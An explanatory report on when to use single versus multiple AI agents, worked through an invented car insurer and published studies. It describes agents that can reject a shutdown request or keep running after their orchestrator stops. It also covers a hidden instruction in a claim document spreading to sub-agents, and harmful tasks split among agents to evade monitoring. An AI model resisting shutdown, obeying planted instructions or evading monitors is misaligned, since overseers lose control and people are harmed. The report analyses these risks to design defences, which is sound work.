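For everyday work, cost matters most when each case is worth little. Suppose a single agent handles a car claim for 20p, and an orchestrator with sub-agents handles it for 80p. On 500,000 claims a year, the insurer would pay an extra £300,000 for the orchestrator and sub-agents. It would recover that money if they prevented one £600 mistake in every thousand claims. Cost is therefore a good reason to use a single agent for simple customer questions, but a weak one for large claims.

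### Approval

Before a company lets an agent deal with customers, someone has to judge what could go wrong. A risk assessor can make a fairly complete list of failures for a sub-agent that estimates repair costs from photographs. The estimate may be too high, too low or missing, and a payment limit contains the damage. An orchestrator that decides during the run how many sub-agents to start and what to tell them is much harder to assess, because its steps depend on the claim and on what the sub-agents report.

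Testing each agent separately does not solve the problem because, as Reid and colleagues point out, agents can behave in ways together that none of them shows alone. They add that a running agent may interpret an instruction differently from how the person meant it, and that nobody can fully prevent this when designing the system.

A project may then stall, or its managers may narrow it until the assessors can describe it. The insurer might first stop the agents from contacting repair shops, then from making payments, and then stop the orchestrator from changing the order of the work. One agent may then be enough for the remaining work.

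This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, and no one has counted how many multi-agent projects risk departments have stopped or scaled back. Reid and colleagues found that companies consistently gave agents less freedom in riskier uses, which is why customer-facing agents were narrow. They see the main barrier as an organisation's ability to govern such systems, since the technology is easy to obtain. Even start-ups, which accept more risk, mostly supplied narrow agents, perhaps because their customers would not approve anything else.

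Adoption fits this explanation better than it fits the performance results. In tests by Kim and colleagues, teams of agents had their largest advantage over single agents in financial research and did slightly worse than single agents in software engineering. Yet orchestrators are most common in coding tools, while regulated firms such as banks tend to keep customer-facing agents narrow. Automated tests can check code before anyone uses it, which makes a team of coding agents easier to approve. The comparison is rough, because the finance test covered research rather than dealings with customers. Developers also use several agents to save time.

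Whether a system is approved depends more on how much freedom its agents have than on how many there are. A router that passes each message to one of five narrow specialists is probably easier to approve than a single agent with access to email, customer records and payments. The need for approval therefore favours simple systems, which often have one agent. It affects all three configurations, but especially dealings between organisations, where the assessor would also have to predict the behaviour of an agent that someone else can change at any time.

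### Missing infrastructure between organisations

Suppose the insurer's agent asks a repair shop's agent for a quote. The insurer needs to know which business the other agent represents and whether that agent has authority to commit the business to a price. Both companies also need a record to consult if they later disagree. Reid and colleagues list identity registries, shared logs, reputation systems and payment systems as infrastructure that can support dealings between agents. The insurer can build all of these for its own agents, but several companies have to agree on them for dealings with outsiders. Work on common identity standards is at an early stage.

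The companies also have to agree on what terms mean. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange forms with fixed fields, such as a claim number and an amount, instead of free text. But the companies may still interpret a field differently. The shop may use "completion date" for the day it finishes the repair, and the insurer for the day the driver gets the car back. Both agents can then fill in the form correctly, and the companies may still dispute two days of car hire.

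A company can avoid most of these difficulties by automating only its own side, as Walmart did when its chatbot negotiated with human suppliers. A clerk at the repair shop can ask what "completion date" means and phone the insurer if a message looks suspicious. Missing infrastructure explains well why agents of different organisations seldom deal with each other, but not why a company would avoid an orchestrator or peer agents of its own.

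### What better models would change

Better models both strengthen and weaken the performance argument for single agents. As single agents succeed at more tasks, a team has less room to improve on them. But newer models also coordinate better. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, older models such as Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting changes, and the proportion accepted into the shared code fell steeply as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts, but only because each agent largely kept to its own files. Agents on Sonnet 5 worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted. The games were bad in every case, so better coordination did not yet produce a better result.

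Coordinating agents should also become cheaper, partly through better tools. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that a new way of organising agents built a database program at a fraction of the cost of an older way, with similar quality. Cursor, which employs Lin and sells coding agents, ran the experiment. Single agents will become cheaper too, so the choice depends on how much more a team costs than one agent.

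Better models may not make approval easier. A better model makes fewer mistakes on a given task, but it can also do more things, so the assessor has more to check. Better ways to test whole systems and to undo their actions would probably help more than a better model alone.

When agents from different organisations interact, an agent with a better model could notice that "completion date" is ambiguous and ask what it means. But however intelligent it is, it can't confirm from a conversation alone that the other agent represents the repair shop, and it can't make a promise legally binding. Companies, standards bodies and legislators have to provide ways to do both.

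### The limits of a single agent

The case for single agents is weaker when one agent has to keep track of a lot of information. Everything it reads and does adds to its context, and Reid and colleagues note that agents can forget important details or drift from the task as the context grows. Tran and Kiela's argument assumes that the agent uses its whole context perfectly, and they expect teams to become competitive with single agents when it doesn't. One agent can easily handle a claim for a dented door, but it might struggle with a dispute over a factory fire that involves thousands of pages of reports and invoices.

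A single agent may also have access to too much information. Reid and colleagues explain that developers train language models mainly for conversations with one user, so the models cannot reliably keep several counterparties' information apart within one context. If the insurer uses one agent to negotiate with three repair shops, the agent may reveal the first shop's price to the second. The insurer can prevent this by running three agents, each of which receives only one shop's messages.

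Separation of duties is another reason for more than one agent. Companies have long barred employees from both starting and approving the same important transaction. An agent that estimates the damage, accepts the claim and pays the driver breaks this rule, and a driver with a doctored photograph has to deceive only one agent. A second agent can restore the separation if it has different permissions and looks at different evidence. If it runs on the same model and looks at the same photograph, it may well make the same mistake.

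The insurer can keep one agent and have a person, rather than a second agent, approve its payments, which is easier to explain to a risk department. This works for 50 claims a day, but with 5,000 the insurer would have to hire many more people, let the reviewers skim, or give part of the checking to another agent.

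## Why can a group of safe agents be unsafe?

An agent that does its own job well in testing can still contribute to a bad result when it works with others. Reid and colleagues made this the premise of their 2025 report. Some requirements apply only to the whole system, so a test of one agent can't show whether the system will meet them. For example, two departments' agents may together exceed a company-wide limit, or competing sellers' agents may keep their prices high. When agents' dealings with each other contribute to a breach of such a requirement, the breach is an *interaction failure*. These failures can occur under an orchestrator, among peer agents and between organisations.

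### Errors that add up along a chain

Suppose the invented insurer's claims process has ten steps, each depending on the one before, and agents get each step right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody catches them, about 82% of claims (0.98¹⁰) will go through all ten steps correctly. Every step would meet a 95% reliability requirement, but the insurer would still get about 18% of claims wrong.

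The same arithmetic would apply to a single agent that carried out all ten steps, but handoffs add a difficulty because the next agent often sees only the result of the previous step. If the damage agent guesses a figure from a blurred photograph and passes on "£900", the agent that calculates the payment can't tell that £900 was a guess. A single agent would still have the photograph in its context.

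Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory's schedule, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses. These three agents do their own jobs correctly. Reid and colleagues argue that a language model typically accepts such a figure, whereas a human colleague might question it.

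Checks can make the chain much more reliable. If a check after every step finds 80% of the errors and the agent corrects them, each step becomes 99.6% reliable and the whole chain succeeds 96% of the time. A single check at the end that finds 80% of wrong claims would let through about as many wrong claims, but it would send 15% of all claims back for rework. By then an agent might already have paid the driver or ordered a new door. But if each of the ten checks along the chain wrongly rejects 5% of correct work, about 40% of claims will be stopped unnecessarily at least once.

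The 82% figure is too low if the agents tend to fail on the same claims. In the extreme case, every step goes wrong on the same 2% of claims, so the chain succeeds on the other 98%. But when agents vote or check each other's work, shared errors make the group less reliable than independent errors would.

### Errors that agents share

Suppose three agents judge whether the damage to a car fits the driver's story, and each errs on 10% of claims. The insurer follows the majority, which is wrong when at least two agents err. If their errors are independent, this happens on 2.8% of claims (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

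Now suppose half of each agent's errors have a common cause, such as a kind of doctored photograph that the model used by all three fails to detect. The common cause affects 5% of claims, and the vote is wrong on all of them. On the remaining 95%, each agent errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which adds another 0.8 percentage points to the vote's error rate.

| Share of each agent's errors that hit all three agents | Wrong majority votes |
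|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| Half | 5.8% |
| All | 10% |

In the last case the insurer pays for three agents and gets the reliability of one.

Different language models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked a wrong answer at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even those from different developers.

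This measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question. Some of the agreement may also come from questions with one very tempting wrong option, or from mistakes in the answer key. Still, when two agents give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to prompt someone to check.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. If *k* models' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes, and adding more models with the same correlation would not raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9%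 of the time. If they had voted independently, their unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong.

Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, and several of the models are now old, so 90.9% is a poor guide to how often today's models are right when they all agree. However, the number of effective votes stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on other tasks, including one where the panel was right 93% of the time. Similarly, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a Colombian law exam, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose a different answer.

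An organisation might hope to solve this by buying its checking agent from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much that helps. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then both accept the same false claim at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

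If a model and its checker each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both err together 1% of the time. In one test, Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, which raises the joint error rate in the formula to 4.2% and 3.3%. With a same-family checker that errs only 5% of the time, the joint rate is 2.9%, so a more accurate checker can help more than one from a different family. Their measurements also show little benefit from mixing families. Same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims and mixed pairs 8.9%, but same-family pairs did slightly better on a second measure. They tested only models with downloadable weights, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

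They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The insurer could ask two models whether the policy covers hail and, separately, whether it excludes hail. If both models say yes to both questions, they share at least one wrong answer. The method misses shared errors when each model's answers are wrong but don't contradict each other.

Similar agents can cause problems even when none of them holds a false belief. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They sent requests up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of their 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different information and run on different models.

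### Agreement that spreads

Agents can make correlated errors without communicating, but they can also talk each other into a mistake. Reid and colleagues call this *conformity bias* and link it to the tendency of language models to be too agreeable. Each agent that agrees adds to the pressure on the next to agree. If the insurer's fraud agent reads "the estimate looks fine" before it sees the photographs, three approvals on a claim may rest on a single examination.

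In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five agents handle a medical case one after another. The second agent proposed the treatment that clinical guidelines support. The third, instructed to act as a biased senior doctor, proposed a wrong one. The fourth audited the plans, and the fifth wrote the final version. All ten runs ended with the right treatment. In ten further runs, the experimenters told the last two agents that the senior doctor was highly experienced, but also that authorities can be wrong, and every run ended with the wrong treatment. Twenty runs of a scripted scenario don't show how often a job title would mislead agents elsewhere, but they are a reason not to name an agent "senior assessor" without good cause.

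The same researchers tested how majorities influence a decision by having agents debate how to fix an overheating phone. Some agents had read customer reviews and favoured slowing down the processor. Others, the engineers, had diagnostic logs and favoured a software patch, which was the correct remedy. A moderator agent made the decision. When the review readers outnumbered the engineers seven to three, the moderator chose the wrong remedy in six of eight runs. When the engineers were in the majority, it did so in one of eight.

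A third experiment is less convincing. Ten agents assessed a false news story, and a summary agent called the story true in six of ten runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that it conformed to the majority. But in four of those six runs, the panel had judged the story fake more often than true, and the summary agent went against them, perhaps because the story came from well-known outlets and had many views. This looks more like a bad decision by one agent in a powerful position, and measures against conformity would not necessarily prevent it.

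### Evidence that stays with one agent

A group can also reach the wrong conclusion even when its members together have all the facts they need. Suppose four of the insurer's agents must decide whether to repair a car or write it off. All four have the same three facts in favour of repair. Each also has one fact in favour of writing the car off that the others lack. Every agent therefore sees three facts against one and prefers repair. If all the facts count equally, the group should write the car off, because it has four facts in favour of that and only three in favour of repair. The group will discover this only if the agents share the facts that only they have, even though each of those facts looks like a minor objection to the agent that has it.

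Psychologists call this a *hidden profile* and have studied it in human groups since the 1980s. The main result, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), is that people spend much more time discussing what everyone knows than what only one member knows.

Anthropic's experiment divided the evidence among four agents, and these groups did much worse than a single agent with all the facts. The facts that all four agents shared pointed to the worse option, and the agents voted after a discussion. Anthropic ran 400 discussions for each model, and only the groups running on Mythos 5, the strongest model, did better than chance.

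*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) found a similar loss with 15 models from other developers. Over 65 tasks, groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. Larger groups did worse than smaller ones. In one task, the agents had to choose where to evacuate people. One agent knew that the river was just below the bridge, and another knew that a dam upstream was about to release water. Only an agent that knew both facts could clearly see that the bridge was dangerous. Agents used such facts well once one of them had mentioned them, but they rarely asked what the others might know.

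Human groups have the same difficulty, though their accuracy fell less in this comparison. On three of the tasks, they were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, against 60.4% when everyone had all the facts. For GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, the figures were 23.3% and 73.3%.

Both experiments were designed so that the shared facts favoured the wrong answer. In ordinary work the shared facts will often favour the right one, and the group will then do well without pooling what each agent alone knows. The results therefore show how badly agents handle misleading shared facts, but not how often agents will encounter them.

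Better models may help. Mythos 5, a newer model, did far better than the others in Anthropic's test, although Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well groups of its agents did. Li and colleagues also improved the results substantially by giving the agents a structured way to communicate. The insurer could require each agent to list its facts before any of them states a preference. Instructing agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter is riskier because, as Anthropic points out, it would also make them easier to deceive.

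### Problems that no agent takes on

Sometimes an agent notices a problem and does nothing about it. People in a group tend to do less about an emergency than they would alone, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in agents.

In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. No program could meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would raise the average cost to $1,445. The agents had to choose how much safety to give up to save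 money.

Srinivasan and colleagues gave the task either to a single agent or to a project manager with eight coders, all on the same model. The manager divided the program into eight parts, and the coders could not message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

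In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles from a set in which the popular ones were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on a different task.

To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data and to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. A coding agent that had written its own part correctly would treat the failure as another agent's job or explain it away. This can be reasonable, since developers train agents to follow instructions and not to interfere with work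 outside their task.

Differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap. In the news task they accounted for 16%, which could have been chance. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation of the sepsis result but leaves most of the news result unexplained. Even the 84% doesn't prove causation, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. The model that read the transcripts also had each program's score, which may have influenced its judgement, although it had to support each finding with a quotation.

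Srinivasan and colleagues did assign the remedies at random, so the evidence for them is better. The table shows the average change in safety score across all five models, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary team.

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| A group chat for all agents | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| A coder named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| A written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
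| Safety lead and specification together | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent in place of the team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work, and the coders received it with their tasks. The specification seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious, and it did not make agents test more. Teams with both remedies scored higher than single agents in the sepsis task and closed about two thirds of the gap in the news task. The safety lead alone did little to improve the news recommender.

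The group chat did not reliably help. In the sepsis task, it raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by three. Critique did not reliably help either, whether the coders reviewed each other, the manager reviewed everyone, or each coder had its own reviewer, even when the researchers asked the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety also did not consistently close the gap. Naming one agent as responsible for safety and giving it the power to act worked better, at least in the sepsis task.

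All the agents were Claude models, and a safer program was always more expensive or less popular. Some companies might accept a different balance between safety, expense and popularity than the single agent chose. But a company should at least choose that balance deliberately, and in these teams it shifted because of how the manager divided the work.

### When agents can check each other

There is a good case that several agents are safer than one. Some of a model's errors are random, so a second attempt can catch them, even from the same model. A majority vote can therefore beat a single answer, as it did in one study that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed. The sepsis teams with a safety lead and a specification also show that a well-organised team can be at least as cautious as a single agent.

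How much agents gain from voting depends on whether they fail on different cases. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, so no vote among their answers could be right more than 94.8% of the time. The 5.2% estimate is rough because it rests on 17 problems, but it is about two and a half times what a standard calculation from the correlations between pairs of models would predict. A buyer who compares models two at a time may therefore expect too much from a large panel. Chen concludes that combining models rarely beats the best single one without a good way to tell which model to trust on which question.

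A check that uses a different method can catch errors that another vote would miss. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends human review, fixed rules, or models with a substantially different training history. A simple program that compares each payment with the policy's limit will not share a language model's blind spots. A second agent on the same model can also help if it looks at different evidence, rather than only the first agent's summary.

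Checking also works better when it is easier than the task itself, as it was for the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Verifying that a repair estimate is fair is much harder, so a second agent's approval of it is weaker evidence.

Finally, a check has to be able to change what happens. At the insurer, the checking agent should see the claim before the payment goes out and have the power to hold it. The insurer can measure the protection this gives by submitting claims with known faults and counting how many get past both agents. If it instead tests the two agents separately and multiplies their error rates, it will probably overestimate the protection.

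## What goes wrong when an orchestrator manages other agents?

An orchestrator can hold a claim back before payment, so it is a natural place for a check. But it also interprets the goal, divides the task among sub-agents, decides how much to tell them about the case, judges their results and combines them. Any of these steps can fail, even on a simple claim.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a driver covered by the invented insurer sends three photographs of the dented door with a note: "I scraped a bollard on Tuesday. The scratch on the back wing is old." Under the driver's policy, the insurer pays an approved shop to repair the car instead of paying the driver.

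Suppose an insurer tells an orchestrator to "settle the claim", and the orchestrator wrongly takes this to mean a cash payment. Its sub-agents then calculate the cash amount correctly, but they are unlikely to notice the orchestrator's mistake because each sees only its own part of the task.

An orchestrator may divide the work badly even if it understands the goal. For example, when handling a car insurance claim, it might assign one sub-agent each to the policy, the damage and the accident report, but none to check whether the driver has already claimed for the same door. The insurer may then pay for the same dent twice even though all three sub-agents do their jobs correctly, and nothing in their results would show that a check was missing.

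The orchestrator may also leave out context. If it forwards the photographs without the driver's note, the damage agent includes the old scratch and returns £1,100 instead of £700. Reid and colleagues describe this pattern, in which a sender omits something important and the receiver fills the gap without asking. The damage agent has little reason to ask, since it doesn't know there was a note.

Next, the orchestrator may accept a faulty result. For example, if one of three photographs fails to load, the damage agent may base its estimate on the other two and send a reply that looks like any other estimate. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in an experiment where agents estimated probabilities. The later stages of a pipeline produced a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages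 had any substance.

Finally, the agents' results may conflict. The policy agent reports that the policy covers collisions with bollards, while the agent reading the accident report finds that the dent is too high for a bollard. Both can be right, but if the orchestrator combines them into "covered, with a minor inconsistency", it hides the finding that should have stopped the payment. *ToMAS* (2026), a study that builds a test from recorded failures of multi-agent systems, notes that agents often fail to combine information spread among them even when their messages are delivered.

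Checking the sub-agents' results could catch the last two failures but would probably miss the first three. To catch those, the insurer would have to compare the proposed settlement with the driver's original claim and the policy, because a reviewer that starts from the orchestrator's plan would repeat the misreading. Reid and colleagues recommend checking against the user's original task as well as checking whether each agent did its own part.

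### How often do agents miscoordinate?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is an early attempt to count such failures, and the best known. It examined 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks for building multi-agent systems. With the help of six expert annotators, it distinguished 14 kinds of failure in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. Misalignment between agents accounted for about 32% of the failures. Reid and colleagues, who cite this finding, list examples such as withholding information, failing to ask for clarification and drifting away from the task.

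The 32% is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how often the systems failed. It is also a poor measure of how much goes wrong because agents work together. The category includes agents that announce one action and take another, which a single agent can also do, although the mistake does more damage when other agents rely on the announcement. The category may also be missing some relevant failures, since an orchestrator's bad division of a task might well count as a design fault instead.

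The study used models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so its percentages are mainly of historical interest. Its findings about causes may stay relevant for longer. Cemri and colleagues found that standard communication protocols were often not enough on their own, and that agents assigned to verify results often checked them superficially. Two improvements to a system's design produced worthwhile gains of 9.4% and 15.6%, but many failures remained.

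Later work leaves the count largely intact but makes it harder to interpret. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows one failure to have several labels, because several causes can interact. The insurer's £1,100 estimate is an example, since the failure required both an omitted note and an orchestrator that didn't question the figure. An analyst limited to one label could reasonably choose either, and the choice would change the categories' shares. The study covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often agents misunderstand each other and still reach the right one.

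*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* compared three of the failures it reported with the 2025 categories. Two matched clearly. In the third, agents seeking a consensus settled around a midpoint, and the nearest category fit only approximately. Three cases are very few, but they suggest that the categories remain useful though incomplete.

### Can later agents repair a bad plan?

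A mistake in the plan would matter less if later agents usually corrected it. Barrak (2025) tested this in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, using three agents that worked in sequence on each of 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak filled the roles with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight arrangements.

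One study concluded that the planner's error rate was the strongest predictor of failure. Later agents had low repair rates, from 1.3% to 10% depending on the model and role. Results were more varied for the arrangements that began with GPT-4o, the weakest planner.

| Questions | GPT-4o's first answer wrong (average of both arrangements) | Final answer wrong when GPT-4o filled all three roles | Final answer wrong when Claude and then Gemini followed |
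|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised exams | 40.5% | 22.8% | 9.1% |
| Programming | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| Logic | 28.6% | 28.6% | 19.4% |

In programming and logic, two more passes by the same model did not change the error rate. The stronger models corrected many more mistakes. Across all eight arrangements, the first answer was wrong 901 times and the final answer about 690 times, so the later agents must have corrected at least 23% of the first mistakes, though most remained in the final answer. The low repair rates are probably percentages of all answers, including the many that were already correct.

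It is also doubtful that the stronger models repaired earlier mistakes. Gemini's error rates when working alone were 7.6% on the exam questions, 0.8% on the programming questions and 15.6% on the logic questions. The team that ended with Gemini did no better than Gemini alone, and it did worse on logic, perhaps because the earlier answers misled Gemini. A company that can afford a strong model for the final review should consider using it for the plan. Barrak also recommends putting Gemini first.

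The "plan" in this study was a candidate answer to a question that all three agents could read. The insurer's sub-agents usually can't see the whole claim, so they have even less chance to notice that the orchestrator misunderstood it. But they can ask questions, while Barrak's agents could only keep or change an answer. The study is a good reason to check plans carefully, but its percentages don't apply to an orchestrator. For a large claim, a person could read the plan before the sub-agents start, when it is still easy to correct.

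### Handoffs with required fields

Many mistakes happen when one agent describes a task to another in ordinary prose. In a *structured handoff*, the sender instead fills in a form with fixed fields, and software can reject the form if a required field is empty.

Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney the following week, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. Without a form, the chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate summary of the request that omits the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as most travellers are, and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. With a form, the fields for airport and cabin class are visibly empty, so the booking agent stops and asks the chatbot to get the details from the contractor.

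The form helps because an agent is more likely to notice an empty field than an omission in a fluent paragraph. The insurer's form for the damage agent could have fields for the claim number, the photographs and any earlier damage. To fill in the last field, the orchestrator would have to look for the driver's remark about the scratch.

However, a form only covers omissions its designer foresaw. Without a field for earlier damage, the same form would look complete. An agent can also fill a gap with a guess. If the chatbot had entered the head office's airport, the booking agent would have had no reason to stop. Requiring the agent to give a source for each value, such as "contractor's message" or "assumed", would reveal some guesses, provided the agent reports them honestly. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest that logs should record both a message and what an agent inferred from it.

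Forms can't correct a misread goal either, and they may remove useful information. If the driver mentions that the door now opens by itself on the motorway, the orchestrator may have no field for it. A free-text field would preserve the remark but bring back some of the ambiguity. Barrak found that strict handoffs sometimes limited the later agents and slightly lowered accuracy.

It is unclear how much of the measured benefit comes from the handoffs themselves. Barrak's largest gain came when he added structured handoffs to a team of three Claude agents and their accuracy on the programming questions rose from 61% to 98%. But Claude's first answer in the structured arrangements was right about 96% of the time, compared with 54% when Claude worked alone, so most of the gain appeared before any handoff took place. The structured version may have given Claude clearer instructions or made its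 answers easier to score. Structure made little difference on the logic questions.

Reid and colleagues cite this study when they rank structured handoffs among the most effective ways to prevent errors from spreading. The travel example is a better argument for structured handoffs because it shows the mechanism. The forms are probably worth the effort for routine claims, where the insurer knows which facts matter. For an unusual claim, the orchestrator should also send the original documents.

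### One mistake reaches every sub-agent

An orchestrator's mistake can affect all of its sub-agents at once. Suppose it records the accident's year as 2025 instead of 2026. The policy agent then reads an expired policy, the damage agent uses old prices, and the third agent searches the wrong year for an accident report and finds none. The answers about cover and price are consistent with each other, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake. The missing report might, if the orchestrator treats it as a warning instead of carrying on without it.

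A deliberate attack can spread in the same way. A driver could attach a document with a hidden instruction to treat the claim as already approved. If the instruction deceives only the damage agent, it may distort one estimate, but if it deceives the orchestrator, all the sub-agents may receive it as a normal part of their task. Reid and colleagues point out that developers generally don't train language models to question the authority of whoever instructs them.

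Dividing a task also makes it harder for a sub-agent to recognise that the whole task is harmful. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which attackers split harmful tasks among agents and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch them.

Orchestrators can also drop warnings when they shorten sub-agents' reports. The damage agent may report "£700, but the lower edge is blurred and there could be rust underneath", which the orchestrator shortens to "repair cost £700" for the claims handler. If a second orchestrator manages the first, it may shorten the report again. If each orchestrator passes on 80% of the important warnings it receives, only 64% reach the person who approves the payment. This differs from diffusion of responsibility, in which the sub-agent may never raise the warning.

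The insurer can require sub-agents to put warnings, each with a link to the original photograph, in a field that the orchestrator must pass on unchanged. This gives claims handlers more to read. If sub-agents attach a warning to every estimate, handlers will soon skip the field, so the insurer would have to reserve it for doubts that could change the decision.

### Sub-agents that outlive their orchestrator

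A manager notices the wrong year and stops the orchestrator. But one of its sub-agents may be a separate program that keeps asking repair shops for quotes, although no agent is left to receive them. Reid and colleagues warn that such orphaned sub-agents can keep running without anyone seeing or governing them, though they describe no recorded case. The problem arises only where agents can start other agents.

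The main remedy proposed is to pass the shutdown down the chain. When someone stops the orchestrator, it signals its sub-agents to stop, and they signal any agents they have started. This fails if the orchestrator can't send the signal, for example because it has crashed, or if a sub-agent doesn't obey. A teammate in Claude Code can reject its lead's request to shut down. It is therefore safer if the software that runs the agents keeps a list of them and can stop each one directly.

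A time limit stops an orphaned agent even if nobody notices it. If a damage estimate normally takes two minutes, the insurer could end every damage agent after ten. An agent that waits overnight for a repair shop's answer needs a longer limit, so it could cause trouble for longer if it became an orphan. Even in ten minutes, an orphan could send 18,000 requests at 30 requests a second, the rate that agents reached when they competed for a job queue in one of Anthropic's experiments.

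Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend caps on the number of sub-agents, the rate of their requests and the resources they use. The number of sub-agents grows quickly when they can start agents of their own. If an orchestrator starts five, each of those starts five, and each of those starts five more, 155 sub-agents are working on a claim for one dented door. The platform should enforce the cap for the claim as a whole, because a limit of five for each agent would allow all 155.

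Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. If a sub-agent is shut down after ordering a new door but before recording the order, the insurer has a purchase it doesn't know about. Reid and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints that a long task can return to. A checkpoint restores the insurer's own records, but someone still has to call the supplier about the order. Sub-agents should therefore record that they are about to place an order or make a payment, and then record the result.

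They also note that permission changes have to take effect during a task. Otherwise, if the insurer suspends payments on a suspicious claim, a sub-agent that checked its permission an hour earlier may still pay it.

### One place to check, log and stop

Despite these risks, an orchestrator has advantages. In tests by Kim and colleagues, errors grew less under an orchestrator than in any other kind of team. The insurer can also run checks and keep logs at the points where the orchestrator hands out work and receives results. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identity and recording its actions, messages and intermediate results under that identity. If ten copies of the damage agent work on different claims, the insurer can then find the one that misread a photograph.

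An orchestrator can also improve the work. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks. Those models are now old, and the company found the advantage mainly in questions that split into several independent searches, while judging a car claim can only partly be split that way.

Anthropic's work on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the most useful recent example of a large team of agents under one lead. In the first project, the agents kept each statement and its proof in a separate file that the computer could check independently, so many could work without editing the same text. In the second, which used 1,000 agents, Martin and colleagues imposed very little structure. They told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the 999 helpers to expect work from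 the lead and ask it about unclear tasks. Software also sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to continue.

The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Helpers could look up the state of the project themselves, so the team depended less on the lead's memory and summaries. The lead was in charge of the work, but not all messages and records had to pass through it.

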